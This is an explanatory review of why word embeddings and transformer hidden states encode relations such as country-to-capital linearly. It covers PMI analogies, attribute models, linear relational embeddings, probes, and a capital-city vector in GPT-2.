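| Relation | Median count of a pair in Wikipedia | Variance of shifted PMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
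| Common capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| World capitals | 980 | 0.496 | 93.2% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 1.160 | 87.2% |
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 1.991 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, accuracy and variance were correlated at −0.70. Currencies do badly partly because they rarely appear next to their countries in the text, which makes the estimates unreliable (frequency also matters for relations inside language models). But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because city–state pairs occur together more often than pairs from any other relation and still do worse than capitals.

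I think this condition mostly restates the parallelogram in terms of co-occurrence counts. It doesn't explain why nearly all capitals should have the same shifted PMI with their countries.

### The paraphrase dispute

Allen and Hospedales tried to supply a reason based on meaning. By their definition, *king* paraphrases the pair {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* have the same distribution as the words around *man* and *royal* where those two occur together. In an analogy, both sides of the paraphrase are pairs. For the capitals, {*Paris*, *Spain*} has to paraphrase {*Madrid*, *France*}. They show that

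PMI row of Madrid = row of Paris − row of France + row of Spain + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error measures how much the words surrounding the two pairs differ. The dependence error arises when the words within each pair occur together more or less often than chance would predict, and part of it can cancel between the two pairs. The derivation requires no assumption about the shape of the space, but the probabilities must be nonzero, and reducing the long PMI rows to short vectors must roughly preserve sums.

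The equation is true of any four words, whether or not they form an analogy, because the error terms include any remaining difference. It explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is small for real ones. Fournier and Dunbar tested this with the BATS questions and 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the necessary pairs, such as *king* and *woman*, ever occurred together within a window of five words. The text contains no surroundings to compare for the other pairs.

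For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased one side of the analogy. If small paraphrase errors explained the right answers, the other side should have ranked near the top. Its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation.

Counts of three words occurring together in such a small window are noisy, so sparse data may explain part of the measured error. But word2vec trained on the same sparse data with the same window and still did as well as expected on BATS. It trains on two words at a time, so it gets no information about which words appear near *king* and *woman* together. The paraphrase equation is correct as algebra, but parallel offsets more plausibly come from the statistics of individual word pairs.

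### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues found a way to derive the matching ratios from such pairwise statistics. They borrowed an idea from psychology, that a list of features can characterise a word, such as royal or not and male or female. In their model, a word is simply a list of attributes with two values each, and there is a word for every combination. The main assumption is that attributes act independently. Each one multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. In the simplest version, the factor for attribute k is 1 + s_k if the two words agree on it and 1 − s_k if they differ, where the strength s_k lies between 0 and 1:

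p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) = (1 ± s₁) × (1 ± s₂) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

PMI(x, y) = log(1 ± s₁) + log(1 ± s₂) + …

A word's PMI row is therefore a sum of parts, one for each attribute, and exact parallelograms follow.

Two attributes are enough for the France–Spain example. Let the country (France or Spain) have strength 0.6 and the type (country name or capital) have strength 0.2. *France* and *Paris* agree on the country but not on the type, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance would give, and their PMI is log 1.28 = 0.247. *France* and *Madrid* differ on both, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a PMI of −1.139. The same calculation fills in the other rows:

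| | France | Paris | Spain | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| Paris | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| Spain | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| Madrid | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |
| Paris − France | −0.405 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0.405 |
| Madrid − Spain | −0.405 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0.405 |

The two capital steps are identical. Each entry has magnitude log(1.2/0.8) = 0.405, with a positive sign for capitals and a negative sign for country names. The strength of the country attribute cancels out. The steps from *France* to *Spain* and from *Paris* to *Madrid* are also identical, at (−1.386, −1.386, 1.386, 1.386). They are 3.4 times as long as the capital steps and perpendicular to them.

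Compressing these rows keeps the parallelogram. Apart from a constant shared by every word, the matrix contains only two patterns, one for country (eigenvalue 2.77) and one for type (0.81). With two numbers per word, the four words form a rectangle, with France at (0.83, 0.45), Paris at (0.83, −0.45), Spain at (−0.83, 0.45) and Madrid at (−0.83, −0.45). With only one number per word, the embedding would keep the stronger pattern, country, so France and Paris would land on the same point. Each additional dimension lets the embedding separate words by one more attribute.

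The argument also applies to attributes with more than two values. A country attribute with nearly two hundred values would contribute its own part to each row in the same way. Continuous attributes, such as the time of year, can instead lead to curved arrangements.

### Why the logarithm matters

Without the logarithm, the factors multiply and the capital step depends on the country. The raw ratios for *France* are (1.92, 1.28, 0.48, 0.32) and those for *Paris* are (1.28, 1.92, 0.32, 0.48). *Paris* − *France* is therefore (−0.64, 0.64, −0.16, 0.16), but *Madrid* − *Spain* is (−0.16, 0.16, −0.64, 0.64). The cosine between the two steps is 0.47, compared with 1 when the logarithm is used.

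The raw matrix also contains the product of the two attributes, a pattern with *France* and *Madrid* on one side and *Paris* and *Spain* on the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.48, compared with 2.4 for country and 0.8 for type. An embedding with too few dimensions to include this pattern would still have exact parallelograms. With more attributes, there is often no number of dimensions that includes every attribute but no interactions. For example, attributes with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 have a product of 0.3, so an embedding of the raw ratios would include their interaction before a separate attribute of strength 0.2.

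As they expected, Korchinski and colleagues found that on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, embeddings built from the logarithm solved more analogies than embeddings built from the raw ratios. The accuracy of the logarithm embeddings levelled off at a high value as the number of dimensions grew.

### Analogies without the pairs

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos showed in 2020 that word vectors still give the right answers to analogies when the training text has no sentence containing both words of any pair in the relation, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*.

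The attribute model explains this well, because information about what type of word *France* and *Paris* each are is spread over their co-occurrences with the whole vocabulary. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 PMI values. Pairs that differ only in one chosen attribute account for 256 of these, less than 0.4%. Setting them to zero hardly affects the leading eigenvectors, and the effect shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Even in the four-word example, where the France–Paris and Spain–Madrid entries make up a quarter of the matrix, setting them to zero lowers the cosine between the capital steps only from 1 to 0.90. Korchinski and colleagues also deleted the pairs from their Wikipedia matrix, one relation at a time, and accuracy barely fell.

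This finding is a problem for the account by Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose condition for parallel offsets depends on how often *France* and *Paris* occur together. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only vectors that reproduce every count, but real embeddings evidently don't need the pair's own count to produce parallel offsets.

The model also works when the vocabulary has gaps. Korchinski and colleagues took 4,096 possible words, kept a random 15% of them and added noise to the co-occurrences. Analogies still worked very well as long as the embedding had at least as many dimensions as there were attributes.

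Real offsets, however, are much less parallel than those in the model. Their average cosine is only about 0.2 for encyclopaedic relations in word2vec. If each offset were the sum of a shared step and a part specific to the pair, and the pair-specific parts were unrelated to one another, the shared step would account for only about a fifth of the squared length. Besides one being a capital, *Paris* and *France* probably differ in ways that *Madrid* and *Spain* do not.

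The noise in the simulations varies randomly from entry to entry, so it averages out. A word pair's peculiarities may not average out, because they affect many context words at once. Korchinski and colleagues mention two further complications: words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. They prove that offsets are parallel when attributes act independently and the pairs differ in the same single attribute. How closely a given relation in real text meets these conditions has to be measured.

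### From word counts to next-word prediction

A transformer predicts the next word from a whole context, so word-by-word counts no longer describe its training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that a different matrix does, with a row for each word and a column for each context. It records only whether the word ever follows the context, and each column is then centred on zero. A model learns the stronger patterns in this matrix first. In a small data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

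The theory assumes that training can set the vector for each context freely, as if the network were a lookup table with an entry for every context. It also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, while those in real models have far fewer.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, address parallel offsets directly. In their model, as in Korchinski's, each word corresponds to one combination of two-valued concepts. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is *king* or *queen*. The scores are dot products of the final hidden state with unembedding vectors, so

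log [ p(queen | context) / p(king | context) ] = final hidden state · (queen − king)

Suppose every context that leaves gender open gives the same odds of female to male, for rulers and actors alike. The offsets queen − king and actress − actor then have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so they can differ only by a vector orthogonal to all of these hidden states. This assumption holds if the concepts are all independent of one another, but Jiang and colleagues call it restrictive.

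Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. If a context settles the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have probability zero. No finite score achieves that, so gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce the error, keeps widening the gap between the two scores. Each adjustment moves the offset along the context vectors, which are the same for all pairs, and together these adjustments eventually outweigh the offset's starting value. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two such offsets approaches 1, but only for a simplified loss with two contexts whose vectors stay fixed.

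"On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models" reports linear structure in simulations and confirms some predictions of its theory in LLaMA-2. The proofs treat contexts as entries in a lookup table, so the result doesn't depend on attention or any other part of the transformer. This makes the result general, but it also means the proofs cover only the final hidden state and the unembedding vectors, not the middle layers.

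### How alignment changes during training

A proof about the end of training may not describe a network whose training stops earlier. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) gives an example from a small simulated model with eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Early in training, labels that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors. Later this similarity faded, and the vectors approached equal distances from one another.

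Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated the whole course of training for a simple case. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour, and they measure the cosine between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue objects. This is the parallelogram test again, with shape in the place of type and colour in the place of country. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the final value of the cosine is

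(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

Here ν_in is the strength of the shape–colour interaction in the input data divided by the strength of shape, and ν_out is the same ratio for the outputs the network must learn. The same kind of interaction kept the raw co-occurrence ratios from forming a parallelogram. If the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in both inputs and outputs, the cosine ends at 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If it is absent from either the inputs or the outputs, the cosine ends at 1.

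Perfect alignment is thus a special case that applies to ordinary classification with separate labels for shape and colour. In next-word prediction, the output is a word sampled from many possible ones, so Yang and colleagues expect that some interaction can remain. This fits the imperfect offsets in real models better than a limit of 1 does.

The cosine can also peak before training ends. When shape is stronger than the interaction overall and the network starts with very small weights, the cosine rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. Larger starting weights lower the peak. A direction's quality may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the data.

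If the outputs are better aligned than the inputs, adding layers improves the final alignment, and later layers are better aligned than earlier ones. Small image networks matched this prediction. Language models may differ, since their clearest probes tend to come from the middle layers, although a clear probe is not the same as a well-aligned offset.

Yang and colleagues could obtain exact solutions only by assuming highly symmetrical data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. They extended the theory only to non-linear networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. For these networks, they proved that two common types of non-linear function never strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it.

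They tested this last result on a transformer, Google's Gemma 4 E2B. For 18 concepts such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like *man* and *hombre*, they measured alignment in the final residual stream. When they replaced the non-linear function in the preceding block with one that passes its input through unchanged, alignment improved for all 18 concepts. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

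The experiment supports the claim that non-linear functions weaken alignment, at least in that one block. It doesn't show how Gemma came to have an English-to-Spanish direction. To find out, researchers could train transformers on texts in which they control how the concepts interact, and check whether the offsets become more or less parallel as the theory predicts.

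## Reading relations from the hidden states of language models

The proofs about next-word prediction do not cover the middle layers, where most of a model's processing happens and each vector holds several kinds of information. The hidden state at *Athens*, for example, contains information about the city, the spelling of the word, and what might come next. Even if each capital differs from its country by the same offset in these layers, the other information in the vectors can hide it.

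### Analogies inside Llama-2

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau tried the word2vec analogies on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and looked for the nearest vector. On analogies like this one, the arithmetic gave the right answer 47% of the time.

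That figure isn't directly comparable with the older scores. Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the same list of pairs, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. But they also kept the question words as possible answers, which made the task harder, and many of the errors were question words.

They suspected that information unrelated to meaning was getting in the way, and they used the model's own attention heads to filter it out. Each layer's attention is divided into several heads, which work separately. In Llama-2-7B, a head's value matrix V reduces a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and its output matrix O expands these to 4,096 again, ready for the residual stream. The product OV therefore determines which part of a hidden state the head passes on. Earlier research by the same group had identified some heads that copy the meaning of a word and others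 that copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model does when prompted with five example pairs.

The heads were chosen using a copying task, so L was not fitted to capitals. Summing the products for all the model's heads helped less on most tasks than using only the chosen heads. The token-copying heads were better for analogies about spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either kind of head worked for plural nouns, but only the token-copying heads worked for verb forms like *search* and *searches*.

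Each product OV can only produce vectors in a 128-dimensional part of the space, but the 80 products in L together cover all 4,096 dimensions, so L doesn't strictly discard anything. Feucht and colleagues therefore split L into components, ranked them by how strongly each one amplifies its input, and kept only the strongest 256. Accuracy stayed the same, so the arithmetic needs at most a sixteenth of the dimensions.

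Opposites still failed. Feucht and colleagues argue that the same step can't lead both from *possible* to *impossible* and back, because it would have to equal its own negative, and only a step of length zero does. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because the word2vec pairs all run from the plain word to the negated one (*likely*, *unlikely*), and a single negating step would be enough for those. Many-to-one relations, such as a word and its first letter, fail as cities and states do, because one step can't take two different words to the same point.

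The arithmetic succeeded even with the question words among the candidates, so the offsets after the transformation must be much more parallel than typical encyclopaedic offsets in word2vec. However, Feucht and colleagues didn't test shuffled pairs of countries and capitals, so the result could still come mainly from a common offset between the region of countries and the region of capitals.

It is also unclear whether a model ever does this arithmetic itself. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* found that analogies written by language models got better ratings when they were closer to a parallelogram, but reported little evidence that the models represent the parallelogram internally. Researchers have to study the model's computation to learn how it gets from Spain to Madrid.

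### Replacing the computation with a matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the", about 20 layers lie between the enriched hidden state at *Davis* and the final hidden state that produces *trumpet*. They tried to replace everything in between with a single formula:

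o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject (Miles Davis), o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object (trumpet), W is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. Each relation has its own W and b, which together form a linear relational embedding (LRE). The name comes from a scheme that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001.

A matrix for GPT-J has almost 17 million entries, far too many to determine from a few examples by ordinary fitting. Hernandez and colleagues took the matrix from the model's derivatives instead. Changing one number in s slightly changes every number in o by some amount. The rates of change for all pairs of numbers form a matrix called the Jacobian, J. If F is the model's own computation from s to o, then near a particular subject s₀

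F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀)

A one-variable example shows when this approximation works. For F(s) = s², the linear approximation around s₀ = 3 is 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Similarly, one matrix can work for all the subjects of a relation only if F is nearly linear across the region where those subjects lie.

Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians and the constants over eight subjects, using the other seven pairs as examples in each prompt. This method involves no training, and in their comparison it did better than regression on eight examples. A regression on eight country–capital pairs is unlikely to learn to predict *Madrid*, but the derivatives come from a network that can already do so.

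### Two tests of the map

The first test, faithfulness, is whether the map's top word for a new subject matches the model's. Hernandez and colleagues included only subjects for which the model gave the right answer.

A map can pass this test even if the model never uses the information in the way the map does. The second test, causality, therefore runs the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, take the final hidden state o′ for someone who does play it, such as Cat Stevens, and work out what change to the subject would produce it:

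Δs = W† (o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the hidden state at *Davis* and running the remaining layers should make *guitar* the most likely next word. W† is an approximate inverse of W that omits its weakest components. An exact inverse would divide by their tiny values, which are mostly noise, and the amplified noise would dominate the result.

The derivatives were too small. Between pairs of countries in the capital relation, the final hidden state changed about four times as much as the matrix predicted. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the steps in which a transformer rescales its hidden states, and they compensated by multiplying W by 2.25. This correction raised average faithfulness over the 47 relations they tested from 43% to 59%. With the multiplier set to zero, the formula gave the same output for every subject but still matched the model 17% of the time. Faithfulness has to be judged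 against a baseline like this, which is higher for relations with few possible answers.

| Relation (GPT-J) | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country and largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country and currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
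| Landmark and country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person and father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company and chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The map matched the model's output on most subjects for 48% of the relations. But none of the linear methods got above 6% for companies' chief executives, even though GPT-J produced the correct name for 69 companies. The model must retrieve these names in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many names to encode linearly at a single layer.

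Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, probably because the edit only needs to move the subject's representation in roughly the right direction for the model's own non-linear layers to produce the answer. Faithfulness requires the map alone to pick one word from the whole vocabulary.

The country-to-capital relation did well on both tests, and faithfulness was 84 to 87% across four wordings of the prompt. But the list has only 24 countries, and each trial used eight of them to make the map and tested it on the other 16. The map also may not be specific to capitals. In many countries the capital is also the largest city, so a map that found each country's best-known city would score well on both the capital and largest-city relations.

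The same maps can reveal information in a hidden state that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the capital. On 11,891 such prompts, covering many relations, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject (*England* in this example) gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

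### One matrix or one arrow

The plain offset is a special case of an LRE in which W leaves its input unchanged. The formula then becomes s + b, which adds the same vector b to every subject. Hernandez and colleagues tested this version with b set to the average of o − s, and it did worse than the full LRE for every group of relations.

Suppose that a country's hidden state has four numbers, two for its capital and two for its language. Let France be (2, 1, 0, 3) and Spain (−1, 2, 1, −1). A matrix that keeps the first two numbers and sets the others to zero maps France exactly to Paris, (2, 1, 0, 0), and Spain exactly to Madrid, (−1, 2, 0, 0). The arrow from France to Paris is then (0, 0, 0, −3), and the arrow from Spain to Madrid is (0, 0, −1, 1). Their cosine is −0.71, so they point in largely opposite directions, because each arrow removes its own country's language numbers. In a transformer,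 the relation from country to capital may therefore be a matrix that acts on each country's vector, with no single arrow shared by all countries.

The parallelogram's other two sides are more closely related. A linear map sends differences to differences, so Madrid − Paris is always W times (Spain − France). The step between the countries therefore determines the step between the capitals, although the two needn't be parallel. In the example, the steps are (−3, 1, 1, −4) and (−3, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.61.

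The failure of the plain offset in GPT-J is compatible with the successful arithmetic in Llama-2 because the two tests differ. Feucht and colleagues compared countries and capitals at the same layer, after filtering. Hernandez and colleagues tested an offset from a middle layer at the subject to the last layer at the end of the prompt, where the vectors serve a different purpose.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the matrix and the constant separately on the BATS word pairs. For inflections and word formation in GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model 90% of the time, and adding the constant raised this only to 95%. For the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40%, and the matrix and constant together reached 61%. Offsets alone couldn't reproduce the grammatical relations, even though inflections had the most consistent offsets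 of any group in word2vec.

The relation between things and their colours showed the reverse pattern in Llama-7B. The matrix alone scored 19%, adding a constant to the subject scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. Xia and Kalita take this as evidence that the model combines multiplication and addition. Part of the pattern might have a simpler explanation, since there are few colours and a constant that favours the common ones will often be right.

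### Frequency in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether the training data could explain why capitals have a good map and chief executives have none. They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models released with their training text and intermediate versions. For OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. Then they made LREs for 24 factual relations and measured their causality.

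Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 90% for relations whose pairs had occurred together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The threshold seems to be higher for smaller models, but three models aren't enough to establish a rule.

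The thresholds held throughout training. Relations with very frequent pairs already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, when OLMo was still a weak model, so its general ability can't fully explain the quality of the maps. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map's causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

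The correlation doesn't show that frequency produces the linear map. Countries appear constantly in text, but questions about them also tend to have a small set of well-known answers, while questions about someone's father or a company's chief executive have hundreds of rare ones. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on text with altered frequencies, which Merullo and colleagues say was too expensive. Word vectors can solve analogies even when no sentence in their training text contains both words of a pair. Without a similar experiment on a transformer, co-occurrence counts might only indicate how familiar the subjects and objects are in general.

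Merullo and colleagues showed that the link is strong enough to estimate frequency from LRE scores. They trained a regression on OLMo's scores and used it to estimate how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's accuracy and confidence. Individual estimates could be far off. *Princess Diana* appeared 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The regression was also much worse at predicting how often a subject and object occur together, which is the count the thresholds are based on.

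### The relation or the subject

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers. They argue that the difference lies mostly in the subject's hidden state. To test this, they computed Jacobians for the prompt "{} is known for", with a country or person in the gap, and averaged them over subjects of the same type. Multiplying the averaged matrix by a subject's hidden state ranks all the words the model associates with that subject. The prompt doesn't mention the relation, and the procedure uses no examples of it.

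They then checked how high the model's own answer for each relation came in the ranking. Across 28 relations, higher rankings went with more faithful LREs, with a correlation of 0.74 that rose to 0.78 after controlling for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared each one. A relation therefore seems to have a more faithful LRE when its answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state before any question about the relation. But both measures rely on the same kind of derivative, so part of the correlation may be a technical artifact.

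Prominence can't fully explain how faithful the LREs are. The capital was among the top five words for only 42% of countries, while the LRE for capitals matched the model about twice as often. The largest exceptions to the ranking's predictions were related to the number of possible answers. The map from a first name to a gender was 29 percentage points more faithful than predicted, since there are only two possible answers. The map from a person to their father, which has many possible answers, was 38 points less faithful than predicted.

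Rohweder and colleagues also found that most of this research is flawed because its tests compare only the first token of an answer. When they asked for the university a person attended, the model's answer began with *University* for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned *University* for everyone would have had a faithfulness of 59% without encoding anything about where anyone studied. They also chose the layer and multiplier using the same subjects they scored, which probably makes their faithfulness figures somewhat too high.

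### What different maps have in common

If each relation had its own separate map, a collection of maps would be hard to compress. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that the opposite is true. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. They replaced them with combinations of a small set of shared matrices:

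W for a relation = c₁B₁ + c₂B₂ + … + cₖBₖ

The matrices B₁ to Bₖ are the same for every relation, and only the weights c differ. With further restrictions on the shared matrices, maps built from fewer than a million numbers were more accurate than those built from the original derivatives.

Christ and colleagues trained the shared matrices on the correct answers, whereas Hernandez and colleagues derived their matrices from the model's own computation, so the compression doesn't mean that the model itself uses such a compact scheme. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

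A second experiment explains some of the redundancy. Christ and colleagues applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait were almost interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 65% in any combination. The map for occupations did better on traits than the map made for traits. Relations whose answers are countries, including those for landmarks and languages, formed another such group. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than encode particular relations.

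If one matrix maps the hidden states of both landmarks and languages to their countries, then it must map the difference between a Spanish and a French landmark to roughly the same vector as the difference between *Spanish* and *French*. The hidden states would then share a component for country across several kinds of subject, as the France–Spain parallelogram requires, even if their full offsets aren't parallel.

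The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, but probably only because *strong* and *strongest* begin with the same token.

Christ and colleagues also tested whether their shared matrices could produce a map for a relation left out of training. Outside arithmetic, this worked only when the training relations included one so similar that its map would have worked just as well. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the system's maps for other additions and subtractions were 96% accurate on average. Numbers may be a special case, since the relations lie in a regular order.

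### Facts stacked in the subject's vector

The invented vectors for France and Spain had a separate part for each fact, and the matrix simply selected one part. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a small transformer can store facts in this way. In their construction, each subject's embedding contains a code for the answer to every relation, and the rest of the network selects the code that the question asks for. For N subjects and R relations, an embedding needs

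6 R log₂ N + 1

numbers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six numbers per relation. The usual alternative treats the network's weights as a lookup table, which has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. With 16 relations, the networks learned every fact using embeddings of 128 numbers, but needed 512 if the embeddings stayed at their random starting values. In the networks with trained embeddings, a separate matrix for each relation could read the answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly.

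The best evidence came from replacing all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, invented random new facts and calculated the embeddings that would encode them. The network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so its weights must contain a general procedure for selecting answers. Networks with embeddings too small for all the facts also made the errors one would expect from such a procedure. With 48 numbers per embedding, 84% of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but belonged to another relation, like giving Spain's currency when asked for its capital. If the errors were random, the share would be 0.4%.

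The evidence is weaker for real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict the unembedding vector of the answer's first token from the subject's hidden state. They tested each probe on subjects excluded from its training data. For facts about people, the probes' top word was correct 58 to 66% of the time at the best layer. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, their accuracy was 53 to 55%, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

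Ravfogel and colleagues present their result as a disagreement with Hernandez and colleagues, who they say found no linear encoding of the answer's unembedding vector. They attribute the difference to their own larger training sets and to a training objective based on the cosine. However, their probes didn't cover a person's parents or a company's chief executive, the relations on which the LREs failed most clearly. The probes covered seven other facts about people, including occupation, religion and country of birth, and other facts about companies.

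An LRE comes from the derivatives of the model's computation, so a failure suggests that this computation isn't linear. A trained probe, however, can find a linear pattern whether or not the model uses it. It can also learn the likely answers from its training subjects. Many people share an occupation or a religion, so a probe can do well on new people by sorting them into familiar groups. A one-to-one relation such as country to capital would be a harder test, because every new country has an answer that wasn't in the probe's training data.

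In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for a few possible answers. For example, it predicted from a sentence's hidden state how likely the model would be to call the sentence's tense past, present or future. The probe's predictions were very close to the model's probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B but clearly less accurate for Gemma-2-2B. The probe also found linear relations that the derivative method had missed. Rewording the question sometimes changed the result.

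If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, such a probe can succeed by always predicting that answer. Valer and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score to detect these cases. A probe can also succeed when the model's answers are wrong. Llama often failed to recognise subjective statements, and the probe could predict its mistakes fairly well from the middle layers.

Neither kind of probe tests whether changing the hidden state changes the model's answer. Ravfogel and colleagues ran this test only in their one-layer networks, and they describe their evidence from real language models as correlational.

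## Changing the country or the relation inside a model

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Hernandez and colleagues did this by inverting their maps, but they had to calculate a separate edit for each pair of subjects. If countries and capitals share directions, one edit should work across many countries and questions. A step from country to capital, taken from a question about Poland, should also lead from China to Beijing. A step from France to Spain should change Paris to Madrid in a question about capitals, and French to Spanish in a question about languages.

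### A capital-city step in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a country-to-capital step in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. They gave the model one solved example, the capital of France, and asked for the capital of Poland. They then compared the hidden state after each layer with the unembedding vectors, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped there. That word was *Poland* at layer 18 and *Warsaw* at layer 19.

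The change came from the feedforward network in layer 19. Every transformer layer has such a network alongside its attention heads, which processes each token's hidden state separately and adds its output to the residual stream. The output that turned *Poland* into *Warsaw* is a single vector, so Merullo and colleagues could save it and reuse it on other prompts. They ran the model on strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the natural next word is *China* and nothing suggests capitals. When they replaced the feedforward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, *Beijing* became the model's top prediction.

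Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from about 10th place to about 3rd in the model's ranking, on average, and the capital ranked first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and the country's own name usually stayed first. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some of the less common countries with their capitals. The same vector raised the capitals of American states from about 17th place to 4th.

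A little algebra shows how one vector can produce so many different capitals. If it is added at the very end of the model, then, ignoring a final rescaling,

new score of a word = old score + saved vector · unembedding vector of the word

The second term is the same whichever country is in the hidden state. With invented scores, the vector could work for China and fail for Armenia like this:

| Hidden state | Word | Old score | Added by the vector | New score |
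|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | China | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| China | Beijing | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| China | Vienna | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| Armenia | Armenia | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Armenia | Yerevan | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| Armenia | Vienna | 5 | +3 | 8 |

The vector favours capitals in general, as the average offset between static word vectors does, so the link to Beijing has to come from the hidden state for China. In the real experiment, attention still runs in the last six layers, so the sum is approximate.

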